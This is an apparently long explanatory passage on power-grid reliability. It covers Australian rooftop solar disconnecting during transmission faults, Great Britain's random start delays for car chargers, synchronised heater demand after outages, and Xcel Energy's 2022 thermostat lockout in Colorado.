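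An average can therefore hide a serious loss for a few households. An average loss of 0.5% across a street of 50 equal solar systems could mean that every home loses 0.5%, or that one home loses 25%. A household losing that much may not know why its output is low, and the utility has less reason to fix the wiring if the inverter keeps the voltage down. Volkmann and Brucke recommend that regulators who require volt-watt response consider requiring utilities to report on voltage too.

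## Rooftop solar disconnecting during faults in Australia

An inverter that measures abnormal voltage or frequency can adjust its power or disconnect. Disconnecting is the right response when a street has lost its supply. But a fault on a transmission line disturbs the voltage across a whole region, and thousands of inverters may then disconnect within seconds. Several faults in Australia have caused 13% to 18% of a state's rooftop solar to disconnect.

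Since December 2021, Australian rules have required new inverters to meet a standard that requires them to stay connected through short disturbances. In early 2022, installers applied the correct settings to only about 37% of new inverters. A proof that assumed these settings would have been wrong for most new systems.

### A tower collapse in South Australia

AEMO's *Trip of South East* (2023) describes how a transmission tower carrying two 275 kV lines collapsed on 12 November 2022, probably in part because of corrosive soil around its footings. Just before the collapse, South Australia was exporting about 208 MW to Victoria over its main connection, and its rooftop solar was producing roughly 470 MW.

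| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:38:55.3 | One conductor of the first line short-circuits to earth, and circuit breakers clear the fault in 82 milliseconds |
| 16:38:55.6 | A second conductor of the same line short-circuits, and the whole line switches off |
| 16:38:56.2 to 56.6 | Two more faults switch off the second line |
| 16:38:57.4 | A smaller parallel line overloads and switches off, which separates most of South Australia from the eastern grid |
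| 16:39 | Frequency rises to 50.53 Hz, and rooftop solar output falls by about 90 MW |
| 16:50 | Frequency dips below 50.15 Hz for 12 seconds, and many inverters return to full output too early |
| 17:05 | Frequency peaks again |
| 17:33 | Frequency falls below 49.85 Hz |

Frequency rose because the state's generators were still producing the power that Victoria had been taking, so a drop in solar output helped lower it. But only a third of the drop was the controlled reduction that the standards require at high frequency. The rest came from inverters that disconnected when they should have kept running.

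AEMO based these estimates on five-second readings from 4,004 solar systems. The estimates agree fairly well with a separately measured 76 MW rise in the demand that larger generators had to meet. About 13% of the state's solar systems disconnected, compared with 5% in earlier disturbances with a similar frequency peak. The voltage dips probably explain much of the difference.

No customer lost power, but about 42% of one manufacturer's home batteries in the state also disconnected and stayed off for a further 75 seconds. Some belonged to virtual power plants that AEMO was paying to steady the frequency, and those plants failed to meet their obligations. A week later, 70% of the same fleet disconnected during fluctuations that were within normal limits. The manufacturer has since disabled the responsible protection setting on batteries that provide this service.

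### Distance and inverter standard

AEMO has studied many such events using data from Solar Analytics, a company that monitors household systems. The table lists the 2022 event and selected events from AEMO's *Behaviour of distributed resources during power system disturbances* (2021).

| Date | Region | Fault | Solar output before | Share disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2018 | Victoria | Faults at a Melbourne substation | 680 MW | 18% |
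| 25 August 2018 | New South Wales | Lightning on the link to Queensland | 500 MW | 18% |
| 18 January 2019 | New South Wales | Line fault in the Snowy Mountains | 1,160 MW | 0.2% |
| 26 November 2019 | Queensland | Equipment explosion at a Brisbane substation | 1,820 MW | 16% |
| 31 January 2020 | South Australia | Storm damage to the link with Victoria | 475 MW | 16% |
| 24 January 2021 | South Australia | Loss of three lines near Adelaide | 576 MW | 17% |
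| 12 March 2021 | South Australia | Fault at Torrens Island power station | 460 MW | 16% |
| 12 November 2022 | South Australia | Tower collapse | 470 MW | 13% |

The percentages are estimated from samples, and the true share could often be five or more percentage points higher or lower. AEMO's *DER behaviour during disturbances* lists eight later incident reports that analyse household devices. The incidents include the loss of two 500 kV lines in Victoria in February 2024, equipment failures in South Australia in March 2024 and a line fault in Tasmania in February 2025.

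Solar systems closer to a fault are more likely to disconnect. In the Snowy Mountains event, the voltage on one phase fell to 0.3 p.u., but few homes were close enough to be affected. The January 2021 faults near Adelaide lowered the voltage only to 0.61 p.u. but disconnected 17% of the state's solar. In the Brisbane event, about 25% of systems within 50 km of the fault disconnected, compared with 16% across Queensland.

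Systems installed under the 2005 and 2015 versions of the Australian inverter standard disconnected at similar rates after voltage dips. The 2015 version seemed to help when frequency fell. In August 2018, when the frequency in New South Wales and Victoria dropped to 48.96 Hz, about 13% of the older inverters disconnected, compared with 5% of the newer ones.

### Why inverters disconnect together

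If a falling tree cuts a street off from the network, the solar panels there must disconnect, because they could otherwise keep the wires live while crews repair them. An inverter cannot detect the break directly. It disconnects when the voltage or frequency goes outside its trip settings, and a distant fault can also cause this.

Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) tested this in a laboratory by lowering the supply to 50 V for a tenth of a second, about as long as a transmission fault lasts. Of 20 inverters set to the 2015 standard, 11 kept running, three disconnected and six reduced their output. Under that standard, an inverter that has cut its output can take six minutes to return to full power, so a brief dip can cause a shortage lasting minutes.

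Some inverters also misread a voltage disturbance as a change in frequency. A fault can suddenly shift the timing of the voltage wave. If an inverter estimates frequency by timing one cycle, which normally takes 20 milliseconds, a shift of 30 degrees (a twelfth of a cycle) can stretch that cycle to 21.7 milliseconds. The inverter then reads 46.2 Hz, below the 2015 standard's trip limit of 47 Hz, although the true frequency has hardly changed. Timing ten cycles instead would give 49.6 Hz, well above the limit.

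Waiting before disconnecting would also prevent this mistake, and the 2015 standard requires inverters to wait at least one second at low frequency. However, in a test with a sudden drop to 45 Hz, eight of the 20 inverters disconnected in less than 0.2 seconds. They could still be certified because the official test lowers the frequency slowly.

Systems of 30 to 100 kW disconnected two to ten times as often as smaller ones. AEMO suspects that the cause is the extra protection equipment distributors require for these larger systems. RACE for 2030, an Australian energy research centre, describes this equipment as a fail-safe between the inverters and the grid that backs up the inverters' internal protection. It can disconnect an inverter even when the inverter's own settings are correct.

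Many rooftop inverters can disconnect at once because frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid and inverters of one model share the same software. They lack the diversity of household loads such as kettles, which neighbours use at different times. When AEMO surveyed manufacturers about inverters built to the 2005 standard, it found that about 19% of the capacity covered was set to disconnect at around 49 Hz. The grid also starts cutting off customers at that frequency to prevent a collapse, so the solar generation would be lost when the shortage was already becoming dangerous.

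In five high-frequency events, 21% to 87% of one company's inverters disconnected, compared with at most 12% for the other manufacturers studied. The company blamed how its inverters measured the grid signal and decided to fix this with a software update.

### The missing response to high frequency

The 2015 standard tells inverters to reduce their output gradually when there is too much power on the grid. Above 50.25 Hz, the permitted output is

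P = P₀ × (52 − f) / 1.75

where P₀ is the output before the disturbance and f is the highest frequency reached so far, up to 52 Hz. At 50.53 Hz, the peak in November 2022, this means a cut of 16%. The inverter must hold the lower output until frequency has stayed at or below 50.15 Hz for a minute.

AEMO found that 30% to 50% of sampled inverters under this standard did not respond as required, although most responded correctly in the laboratory when frequency changed slowly. Wrong settings are a likely reason. Government inspectors visited nearly 1,500 homes and could see the settings in 56% of them. Of those, 32% had incorrect grid protection settings and 37% had incorrect voltage response settings.

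The average output of a fleet of inverters can hide individual failures. When South Australia separated from the eastern grid in January 2020, 35% of inverters did not respond to the high frequency and 12% disconnected completely. These errors nearly cancelled, so the fleet's average output was close to what the standard required. They would not cancel in a low-frequency event, because an inverter that wrongly disconnects makes the shortage worse and the others cannot make up for it.

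### Which settings installers chose

AEMO's *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (2023) traced much of the problem to the settings menu that installers use. All 12 inverters tested under the 2020 standard appeared able to ride through disturbances when set correctly. But many products still offered the 2015 standard as an option, and installers often picked it. Compliance ranged from 10% for the worst manufacturer to almost 100% for the best.

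Removing the old option worked better than training installers. Compliance improved most among manufacturers that hid the old settings or made the new ones the default. AEMO's December 2023 update to *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* estimated that 75% to 80% of new systems had the correct standard selected by early 2023, short of the 90% AEMO wanted for systems installed from December 2023.

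These figures come from the manufacturers, which could see only the roughly 65% of new systems connected to the internet. Distributors' measurements usually gave similar results. One manufacturer reported nearly 100% compliance, but distributors found that fewer than 5% of its inverters adjusted their reactive power as required. The installers had selected the right standard, but doing so did not switch on that function in the product.

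AEMO also reports that at least one approved inverter tested by UNSW did not appear to ride through disturbances, even with the correct settings. Some battery systems include a separate device that can disconnect the whole site, and some manufacturers had left it out of their certification tests. In several other cases, software updates fundamentally changed how installed inverters behaved.

### Planning for a larger loss

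Suppose a transmission fault disconnects a 500 MW generator while rooftop solar is producing 2,000 MW, and 20% of the solar follows. The grid loses 500 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 900 MW of supply. The voltage dip also stops some appliances and machines, which offsets part of the loss. The net loss is

L = G + sS − dD

where G is the generator's output, S is solar output and D is customers' total consumption. The shares of solar and consumption that disconnect are s and d. If customers are using 6,000 MW and 5% of that stops, the net loss is 600 MW.

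Relying on a large drop in demand to offset the lost solar generation would be risky. In high-speed measurements from Queensland, a dip to half the normal voltage cut demand on residential feeders by 4% to 23%. On one commercial feeder, demand initially fell by 20% to 50%, but some of it returned within five seconds.

A larger loss also leaves less time to respond. If the grid loses L megawatts of generation, frequency initially falls at about 50L/(2E) Hz per second, where E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. If E is 50,000, losing 500 MW would lower the frequency from 50 to 49 Hz in four seconds at this initial rate. With a loss of 900 MW, the same fall would take 2.2 seconds.

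When a generator fails without disturbing the voltage, much rooftop solar rarely disconnects. Fewer than 3% of solar systems did so in the mainland cases that AEMO studied. Faults that disconnect both generators and rooftop solar are more dangerous. In March 2017, faults at Torrens Island, 12 km from Adelaide, disconnected 610 MW of generation and about 30% of South Australia's 440 MW of rooftop solar. The solar estimate comes from a small sample, and the true share could have been anywhere from 10% to 59%.

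AEMO's simulations now include these losses and reproduced the share of solar lost in six past voltage disturbances to within about four percentage points. There is less evidence on how inverters respond to falling frequency, so AEMO assumes that those under the 2015 standard disconnect at half the rate it found for older ones in its survey. AEMO (2024) also lists a draft risk study in which it forced 10% of a region's rooftop solar to disconnect.

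A tower collapse in 2022 separated South Australia from the eastern grid for a week. During that time, estimates of how much solar and demand a fault would disconnect determined how much solar the state could use. AEMO's model predicted that a severe fault near Adelaide could disconnect 32% of rooftop solar and 13% of demand. With 1,600 MW of solar forecast for 17 November, the lost solar would have exceeded the lost demand by about 260 MW, but the isolated grid could safely lose only 190 MW.

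The 190 MW could not all be allotted to the loss of solar, because the same fault might also disconnect a power station. Some of the stations that had to stay on to keep the grid stable could not run below 110 MW, which left an allowance of 80 MW for solar. AEMO later reduced this to 70 MW. On the two most difficult days, it found combinations of generators with lower minimum outputs and raised the allowance to 110 MW. The distributor still had to turn off a large amount of rooftop solar, about 410 MW on 17 November.

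The risk of rooftop solar disconnecting also constrains the grid while it is intact. In Western Australia, every 10 MW of non-compliant solar adds 1 to 1.5 MW to the reserve that AEMO must hold when it is sunny. In South Australia, the possible loss of solar has at times reduced permitted exports to Victoria to zero. According to AEMO, this risk has also prevented network companies from scheduling some multi-day repairs during almost entire seasons.

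On 9 August 2019, Great Britain lost more generation than its reserve could cover. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and a large offshore wind farm and a gas power station lost output soon afterwards. Small generators on distribution networks also disconnected, many because their protection relays reacted to a sudden shift in the voltage wave or a rapid change in frequency. The system operator put the total loss at almost 1,900 MW, including about 500 MW from small generators, against a reserve of about 1,000 MW. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic relays cut off more than a million customers. The small generators' disconnection worsened the shortage, whereas in South Australia in 2022 it helped to correct a surplus.

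### Turning rooftop solar off in an emergency

AEMO can also order rooftop solar off before a fault happens. It first did so in South Australia at 2:30 p.m. on 14 March 2021, to keep demand on the grid from falling too low, an event covered in AEMO's *Maintaining operational demand*. AEMO instructs the transmission company, which instructs SA Power Networks. In November 2022, SA Power Networks used four methods, starting with the largest systems:

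1. It switched off solar systems above about 200 kW through its own control system.
2. It told companies known as relevant agents to switch off household systems. Since September 2020, anyone installing solar panels in the state has had to appoint one.
3. It set the export limits of homes with flexible limits to zero.
4. It raised the voltage at substations until some inverters disconnected by themselves.

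The large systems responded as expected, but the relevant agents were much less reliable. They were responsible for 517 MW of solar capacity, but SA Power Networks estimated that installers had set up only 51% of it properly. In routine tests, 75% to 80% of the properly set up systems respond, so only about 40% of the total capacity would be expected to respond.

The storm that accompanied the tower collapse made matters worse by cutting power and communications. The agents reported that about 25% of the systems responded on 14 November, rising to 42% by 17 November. Smart-meter data gave higher figures, 35% and 53%, but these are upper limits because some homes would not have been exporting anyway. The best agents reached 80% to 90%, and the worst may have switched off almost nothing.

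Raising the voltage was the crudest method, but it provided at least two-thirds of the reduction and needed only a working link to the substations. AEMO believes it probably could not have kept the grid secure on the sunniest days without this method. But 10% to 15% of solar systems kept switching on and off, because each disconnection lowered the local voltage enough for the inverter to restart. The shutdown methods may also have cut by up to 30% the capacity of home batteries to steady the grid's frequency.

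Nobody could measure directly how much solar was off, so AEMO estimated the amount by comparing forecast demand with actual demand. For 13 November, a cloudy day, its estimate ranges from 400 to 600 MW. In December 2024, AEMO called for a similar emergency shutdown system across the whole eastern and southern grid, according to PV Tech's *AEMO calls for ‘emergency backstop’ on Australia’s NEM* (2024).

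### What a verifier would need to know

A verifier would need the settings and software versions of the installed inverters, and details of any external protection. An installer's form or a certificate is not enough, as the case of the manufacturer with nearly 100% reported compliance shows. Even reading the settings is not always enough, because an approved product can fail to behave according to its settings.

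The unknown systems greatly affect the worst case. Suppose a grid has 2,000 MW of rooftop solar output, manufacturers can read the settings for 65% of it, and 77.5% of that portion is compliant. If the rest is similar, 450 MW is non-compliant. If the verifier assumes nothing about the rest, the figure could be as much as 990 MW. A fault that also disconnected a 500 MW generator could then remove almost 1,500 MW, even if every compliant inverter stayed on.

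A probabilistic guarantee could be less cautious, but it must not treat inverters as independent. If each of 100,000 inverters had an independent 15% chance of disconnecting, the share lost would almost always be between 14.7% and 15.3%. In the recorded events, the share ranges from under 1% to about 30%, because a fault affects all nearby inverters at once and a software error affects every inverter of the same model. The verifier therefore has to account for the location of the fault and the make of the inverters.

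Predicting how much rooftop solar will disconnect during a fault requires measurements from enough systems. In November 2022, AEMO had data from only 99 inverters installed since the 2020 standard became mandatory. About 8% of them disconnected, with a plausible range of 4% to 15%. If 2,000 MW of such solar faced a similar disturbance, the best estimate of the loss would be 160 MW, but a cautious operator would have to hold reserves for 300 MW. Monitoring more homes would narrow that range, but the measurements would no longer apply once a software update changed how the inverters behave.

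## Devices switching together: Great Britain's random delay for car chargers

A fault can make thousands of inverters disconnect at the same time, and a shared clock or electricity price can make household devices switch on together. Since June 2022, new car chargers sold for homes and workplaces in Great Britain have had to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they start. The delay protects the national grid from a sudden jump in demand. It does little to protect a street cable, because all the chargers are running together after ten minutes.

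### What the rules require

Regulation 11 of *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) requires a charger to pick a new random delay, to the nearest second, each time it is about to start charging a car or change its charging rate. The default maximum is 600 seconds. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely.

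The owner can cancel the delay each time it applies, for instance to charge before an urgent trip. The charger also skips the delay if a smart meter or other device has already applied a similar one, or if the charger is providing a service that needs an immediate response to the grid.

The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) gives grid stability as the reason for the random delay. If many chargers switched on or off at once, for example when power returned after an outage, the sharp change in demand could unbalance the grid.

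Another part of the same rules makes simultaneous starts more likely. Regulation 10 of *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* requires most chargers to come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Owners can change or remove these hours, but many people keep default settings. If manufacturers chose 10 p.m. as the preset start, every charger left on that setting with a car plugged in during the evening would be scheduled to start at the same time.

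### A million chargers in ten minutes

One million 7 kW chargers starting together would add 7 GW of demand. If they start evenly over 600 seconds, about 1,667 start each second, which adds about 12 MW per second. A maximum delay of 1,800 seconds would reduce this to about 4 MW per second.

In the earlier example of a grid with 50,000 megawatt-seconds of energy in its spinning machines, a 7 GW jump in demand would lower the frequency by 1 Hz in 0.3 seconds if no generator responded. With the ten-minute delay, the same fall would take 18 seconds, which gives batteries and many power stations time to raise their output. But the operator still has to supply the full 7 GW within ten minutes. A reserve of 1,000 MW, about what Great Britain held in August 2019, would be used up in 86 seconds, so the operator also needs to forecast the surge.

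If each charger chooses its delay independently and every second is equally likely, the chance that more than 2,000 chargers start in any one second is below one in a billion. The delay would then give a strong probabilistic guarantee that demand rises by no more than 14 MW in any second.

Neither assumption is certain to hold. The regulation requires a random duration but does not require all durations to be equally likely. Chargers of the same model could also generate the same random number if their software bases it on the time at which power returned. If 100,000 chargers did this, they would add 700 MW in one second.

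### Chargers without a working delay

The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which enforces the rules, commissioned a study of how to test chargers. TÜV SÜD's *A Study on Developing Options for Assessing Compliance with The Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes tests in 2022 on two chargers that manufacturers were still developing. One had no random delay yet. The other applied a delay to scheduled charging but not when a user started charging manually, although the rules require a delay in both cases.

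The tests showed that compliance is hard to check, although two unfinished products are little evidence about the chargers now in use. The second charger gave no sign that a delay was under way and did not display its internal clock, so the engineers could not time the delay. They had planned to measure many delays and apply a runs test, a statistical check for patterns in a sequence, but had no measurements. Changing the maximum delay on one charger can also be difficult, because the manufacturer's server may apply the change to every charger connected to it.

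Some manufacturers told TÜV SÜD that their products let the user or another company switch the delay off permanently. This defeats the purpose of the rule, even if only a minority of owners do it. If 10% of the million chargers had no delay, they would add 700 MW at once, as much as the other 900,000 would add in 67 seconds.

The lower limit on the maximum delay is also unclear. TÜV SÜD's test method treats 600 seconds as the lowest maximum that a company may set remotely, but the regulation allows the maximum to be "increased or decreased" and gives no lower limit. A verifier would need to know the setting in use.

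### Why 100 heaters rarely run at once

Before shared schedules, the grid relied on households using power at different times. Suppose 100 electric heaters of 3 kW each run 30% of the time, independently of one another. On average, 30 run at once and use 90 kW, though all 100 could use 300 kW. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 5 heaters. The chance that more than 45 are running at a given moment is below one in a thousand, so an engineer can install a cable rated for much less than 300 kW.

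If the heaters' behaviour is correlated, the standard deviation becomes

σ = √( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

where n is the number of heaters, p is the share of time each one runs, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Even a weak correlation makes a large difference in a big group.

| Heaters | Average number running | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.1 |
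|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 30 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 46 | 1,450 |

With independent heaters, the variation shrinks from about half of the average in a group of ten to 1.5% in a group of 10,000. This is why a street needs more spare capacity per home than a city does. With a correlation of 0.1 between heaters, the variation falls from about two-thirds of the average in a group of ten to half in a group of 100, and adding more heaters barely reduces it further.

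Cold weather makes all heaters run more, and engineers can plan for that by using a higher p. But a shared price, timer or command can raise the number running from 30 to 100 within seconds, with nothing in the weather to predict it.

British policy encourages more of this shared control. In its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), DESNZ sets out a government aim of 10 to 12 GW of flexible consumer demand by 2030 and expects half-hourly settlement to speed up the adoption of remote control. If 12 GW of devices responded to the same price change, demand would still rise by 20 MW per second with a ten-minute random delay.

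### When power returns to cold homes

An outage can also synchronise heaters, without any price signal or command. Homes cool down while the power is off, and when it returns, most heaters switch on together. Engineers call the resulting surge cold load pickup.

A simple model treats each home as a single store of heat:

C dT/dt = Ps − U(T − T_out)

T is the indoor temperature and T_out is the outdoor temperature. C is the heat needed to warm the home by one degree, and U is the rate at which the home loses heat for each degree of difference between T and T_out. P is the heater's power, and s is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off.

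Suppose it is 0°C outside, and each thermostat turns the heater on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C. If C/U is 30 hours and the heater can keep the home at about 20°C by running 30% of the time, it normally runs for 39 minutes and then stays off for 90. Every home whose heater was off when the power failed falls below 19.5°C within 90 minutes. The table shows what happens to 100 homes with this heating cycle, each at a random point in it when the outage began.

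| Length of outage | Heaters running when power returns | Time until the first one switches off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | |
| 30 minutes | 53 | 13 minutes |
| 1 hour | 77 | 26 minutes |
| 2 hours | 100 | 51 minutes |
| 6 hours | 100 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 12 hours | 100 | 4 hours 6 minutes |

After two hours without power, demand returns at 3.3 times its normal level. A longer outage does not raise the peak, because at most 100 heaters can run, but it does make the peak last longer. The duration matters because cables and transformers can often survive a brief overload but not one lasting several hours.

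The multiple of 3.3 is 1 divided by 0.3. On a milder day, when heaters run 15% of the time, demand could return at 6.7 times normal, but the peak would still be 300 kW. Some heat pumps also have electric backup heaters. If a long outage leaves homes cold enough for these to turn on, demand could exceed the usual peak of a very cold day.

In the model, the homes stay synchronised after they recover. After a two-hour outage, every heater has switched off again within 86 minutes, and none runs for the next 55 minutes. Demand then climbs steeply again. Real homes differ in insulation and thermostat settings, so their cycles gradually drift apart. A home's air also warms faster than its walls and furniture, which a single temperature cannot represent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast-Timescale Demand Response of Residential Loads* (Mai, Nekoei and colleagues, 2023) tracks the two temperatures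 separately in simulated houses with air conditioning.

### The rebound after a control event

Switching heaters off remotely has the same effect as an outage. Suppose an aggregator turns off the 100 heaters for an hour to reduce the evening peak, which cuts demand by 90 kW. When it releases them, 77 start immediately and others follow as their homes cool, until about 97 are running 26 minutes later. Demand then reaches 291 kW, about 200 kW above normal, so the rebound is more than twice the original reduction. Releasing the heaters in batches lowers the rebound, but the last homes stay off for longer and get colder.

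Home batteries can cause a larger swing than car chargers because they can switch from exporting power to charging. If 1,000 batteries each export 5 kW during a price peak and then recharge at 5 kW when it ends, demand rises by 10 MW. On the earlier cable where six homes share one phase, exporting 5 kW from each home raises the voltage by 13 V, and recharging at the same rate lowers it by about as much. The switch could make the voltage fall by about 26 V within seconds. With two homes on each phase, the change would be about 4 V.

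Devices limit how quickly a controller can act, even if it corrects its commands every few seconds to try to avoid a rebound. Mai and colleagues simulated air conditioners that each draw 6 kW and must stay off for 40 seconds after stopping, to protect the compressor. Controllers had to make the air conditioners' combined consumption follow a signal that changed every few seconds. One simple controller always chose the homes most in need of cooling. It soon ran out of air conditioners to switch on because most were still in their 40-second wait.

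A controller that planned ahead by optimising the next 60 seconds needed too much computation to handle more than ten homes, even when it acted only every 12 seconds. Mai and colleagues instead trained controllers by trial and error, with each home exchanging messages with a few neighbours. These controllers performed better than the simpler methods in two-day simulations and could handle any number of homes.

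Their training penalized both uncomfortable temperatures and deviations from the target for total consumption. An error of 0.5°C counted as much as an average error of 912 W per home. Neither penalty depends on which homes share a cable, so a controller could meet the total exactly while running every air conditioner on one street at once.

### Extending the delay to heating and batteries

In December 2025, the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) consultation proposed replacing the 2021 charger rules with one set of rules for several kinds of smart appliance. The random delay would also apply to many electric heating systems and to home batteries sold as smart. Users could cancel the delay for a single event but could no longer disable it permanently.

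A device would not apply the delay when following a company's remote instructions. A single command could therefore still start a million chargers together, and the company would be responsible for preventing this. From March 2028, companies that control household devices for the grid or electricity traders are due to need a licence. The UK government intended the licence conditions to stop these companies from endangering grid stability when they adjust delays.

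The consultation also covers outages. When power returns, a remotely controlled device should cancel its old schedule and wait for new instructions, and any device that resumes what it was doing should do so after a random delay. A person who switches something on by hand would not have to wait. These recommendations would be voluntary at first and could become legal requirements from 2029. In August 2026, DESNZ still gave 31 December 2027 as the start date for the main heating and battery rules.

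BEAMA, a trade association for electrical equipment makers, wants the random delays for car charging kept to a minimum. Heating manufacturers told BEAMA that their products should be exempt, because heating is on almost constantly and repeated delays would make homes less comfortable. In the model above, though, a ten-minute delay lets a home cool by only 0.1°C, or by 0.3°C if it is badly insulated and loses heat three times as fast. The delay alone is a weak reason for an exemption, but Citizens Advice has a reasonable concern about people who need predictable warmth and may struggle with complicated controls.

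The stronger objection is that the delay would achieve little after a long outage. When power returns after six hours, the first heater in the model runs for 2 hours 19 minutes. Even if some heaters start ten minutes late, all 100 are on together for more than two hours.

### Ten chargers on one street

The same problem affects car chargers on a cable built for diverse demand. Suppose 20 homes are on one phase of a cable rated at 300 A. On a cold night they use an average of 1.5 kW each for everything except cars, or 130 A in total. A 7 kW charger draws 30 A. Five chargers running at once would bring the load to 282 A, and a sixth would overload the phase.

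If ten homes have chargers and all ten start at midnight, the current reaches 435 A, or 45% above the rating. Suppose each car needs 90 minutes of charging. With random delays of up to ten minutes, the last car starts by 12:10 a.m. and the first finishes no earlier than 1:30 a.m., so all ten charge together for at least 80 minutes. With delays of up to 30 minutes, they would still all charge together for at least an hour.

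The national grid may have plenty of power at that hour. A low national price can make the local problem worse if all ten drivers respond by charging at the same time. A bigger cable would solve the problem, but the street does not need one because the ten cars require 15 charger-hours in total, which five chargers running at once can supply in three hours.

### What each remedy can guarantee

The table compares four ways to charge these cars between midnight and 6 a.m. and shows what each would do if a million drivers used it. "Overload" means more than five of the ten chargers on the phase are running.

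| Method | One million chargers | Ten chargers on one phase |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | Demand rises to 7 GW at 12 MW per second | Certain overload for more than an hour |
| Ten price groups, starting 30 minutes apart | About 2.1 GW at the peak | 5% chance of overload at a given moment in the middle of the night |
| Random start between midnight and 4:30 a.m. | About 2.3 GW at the peak | 8% chance of overload at a given moment in the middle of the night |
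| Local limit of five chargers at once | Up to 3.5 GW at once without a delay | No overload |

The price groups work only if drivers follow the prices, which is not guaranteed, and neighbours are in different groups. The 5% figure assumes that the supplier assigns groups at random. If a whole street joined the same group, perhaps because one salesperson had visited every house, all ten cars would again start together.

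When chargers start at random times over several hours, each one's behaviour follows a known probability. An operator can do something similar by sending a command that each device obeys with a set probability. If a million chargers each start with a probability of 10%, about 100,000 do so, give or take 300, and demand rises by 700 MW with a standard deviation of only 2 MW. The total is this predictable because there are so many devices, and demand on a single street is less predictable. The 8% in the table is the chance of an overload at a single moment, so the chance of one at some point in the night is higher.

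Only a local limit firmly protects the cable, but protecting the national grid also requires a random delay. If local limits let half of the chargers on every street start at midnight, national demand would still jump by 3.5 GW.

The limit also depends on accurate phase records. If the records wrongly place two of the ten chargers on another phase, the controller could let five of the other eight run while those two are also on. Seven chargers would take the current to 343 A.

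Other parts of the British rules make a strict limit harder to enforce. Owners must be able to override remote control of their charging, and a charger that loses its connection must still be able to charge a car. A proof that covers every action the rules allow would have to include all ten chargers running at once. As a partial solution, a disconnected charger could fall back to half power, as South Australian inverters fall back to a low export limit. The rules do not specify how fast it must charge. Ten chargers at 3.5 kW would keep the phase at 282 A, but each car would need three hours, and drivers who overrode the limit could still overload the cable.

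After an outage, the operator can reconnect the network one section at a time. To be safe, it should assume that every heater and charger in each new section will start, and wait for measured demand to fall before adding the next. Suppose a transformer can supply 500 kW and feeds four sections, each with 100 of the example's heaters. Normal demand is 360 kW, but reconnecting everything after a long outage would draw 1,200 kW. The operator can safely connect one section, which would draw 300 kW, but must wait for demand to fall to 200 kW before adding a second.

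This wait could last more than two hours, and heaters in the first section may start again while the second is still warming up. Connecting sections gradually also cannot protect a cable that has only one switch, since all its homes get power back together. If that cable cannot carry every heater at once, some homes need a lower cap on their heating until the others have warmed up.

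## Household override: Colorado thermostats and home batteries in virtual power plants

British drivers can override remote control of their car charging, and many programmes that control household devices allow something similar. On 30 August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy suspended the override for about 22,000 customers in Colorado, who could not change their thermostats for several hours. If households can override, an operator doesn't know how much response it will get, but without an override they have no protection against a command that helps the grid and makes their home too hot.

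### The lockout of 30 August 2022

Xcel's AC Rewards programme was six years old at the time. It paid customers with smart thermostats $100 for joining and $25 a year to let Xcel raise their temperature settings on hot days. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* puts enrolment at 22,190, out of 1.5 million Xcel customers in the state. Xcel confirmed that it had locked 22,000 customers out of their thermostats, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Probably fewer were at home and trying to change the temperature.

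Xcel blamed the emergency on temperatures above 90°F (32°C), heavy use of air conditioning and an unexpected outage in Pueblo. One customer found his thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). A thermostat locked at 79°F still turns on the air conditioner above that temperature, so a home at 88°F probably had a higher setting or an air conditioner that could not keep up.

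The programme's conditions allowed the lock. Xcel's website told customers that they could leave an event at any time, except in rare system emergencies. Under Xcel Energy's 2019 terms for the same programme in Minnesota, customers could leave "voluntary" events but not "mandatory" ones, which Xcel could call only after a Level 2 alert under national reliability rules. Such an alert means a utility can no longer meet its customers' expected energy needs. The terms also let Xcel remove customers who opted out often. In South Dakota, customers who quit within 12 months lost their $75 joining credit, according to Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019).

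Many customers were angry that nobody had warned them. One man told Denver7 that he had never joined the programme or received a reward. A woman in Greeley paid $99 for a repair visit when her home reached 80°F, but the technician found nothing wrong. She was not in AC Rewards, but ten years earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, an older Xcel programme that turns air conditioners off and on remotely.

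Xcel replied that its programmes were voluntary and that it was looking for ways to improve communication. The *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), from its subsidiary Public Service Company of Colorado, does not mention the lockout. It reports more than 6,300 new thermostat participants in the first nine months of 2022 but gives no figure for departures, so it doesn't show whether the lockout led people to leave.

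By August 2026, Xcel Energy promised on its enrolment page that customers could "opt out of any event, any time". In 2024, Google warned on its page for Nest thermostats in the same programme that Xcel might call "critical" events, but also told users they could stop at any time by changing the temperature. Neither page mentions a lock. In August 2025, when high temperatures coincided with another power station outage, Xcel Energy (2025) publicly asked customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher between 3 and 10 p.m.

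### How direct load control works

AC Rewards is a form of direct load control, in which a company adjusts a customer's device itself instead of sending a price or a request. In 2020, a typical event in Colorado had five steps:

1. The thermostat's app notified the customer, usually a few hours ahead.
2. For two hours before the event, the thermostat cooled the home more than usual, on some brands by 2°F.
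3. At the start of the event, the thermostat raised its setting by 4°F, and the air conditioner stopped until the home had warmed to the new setting.
4. The air conditioner then ran less than usual to hold the higher temperature.
5. After four or six hours, the setting returned to normal.

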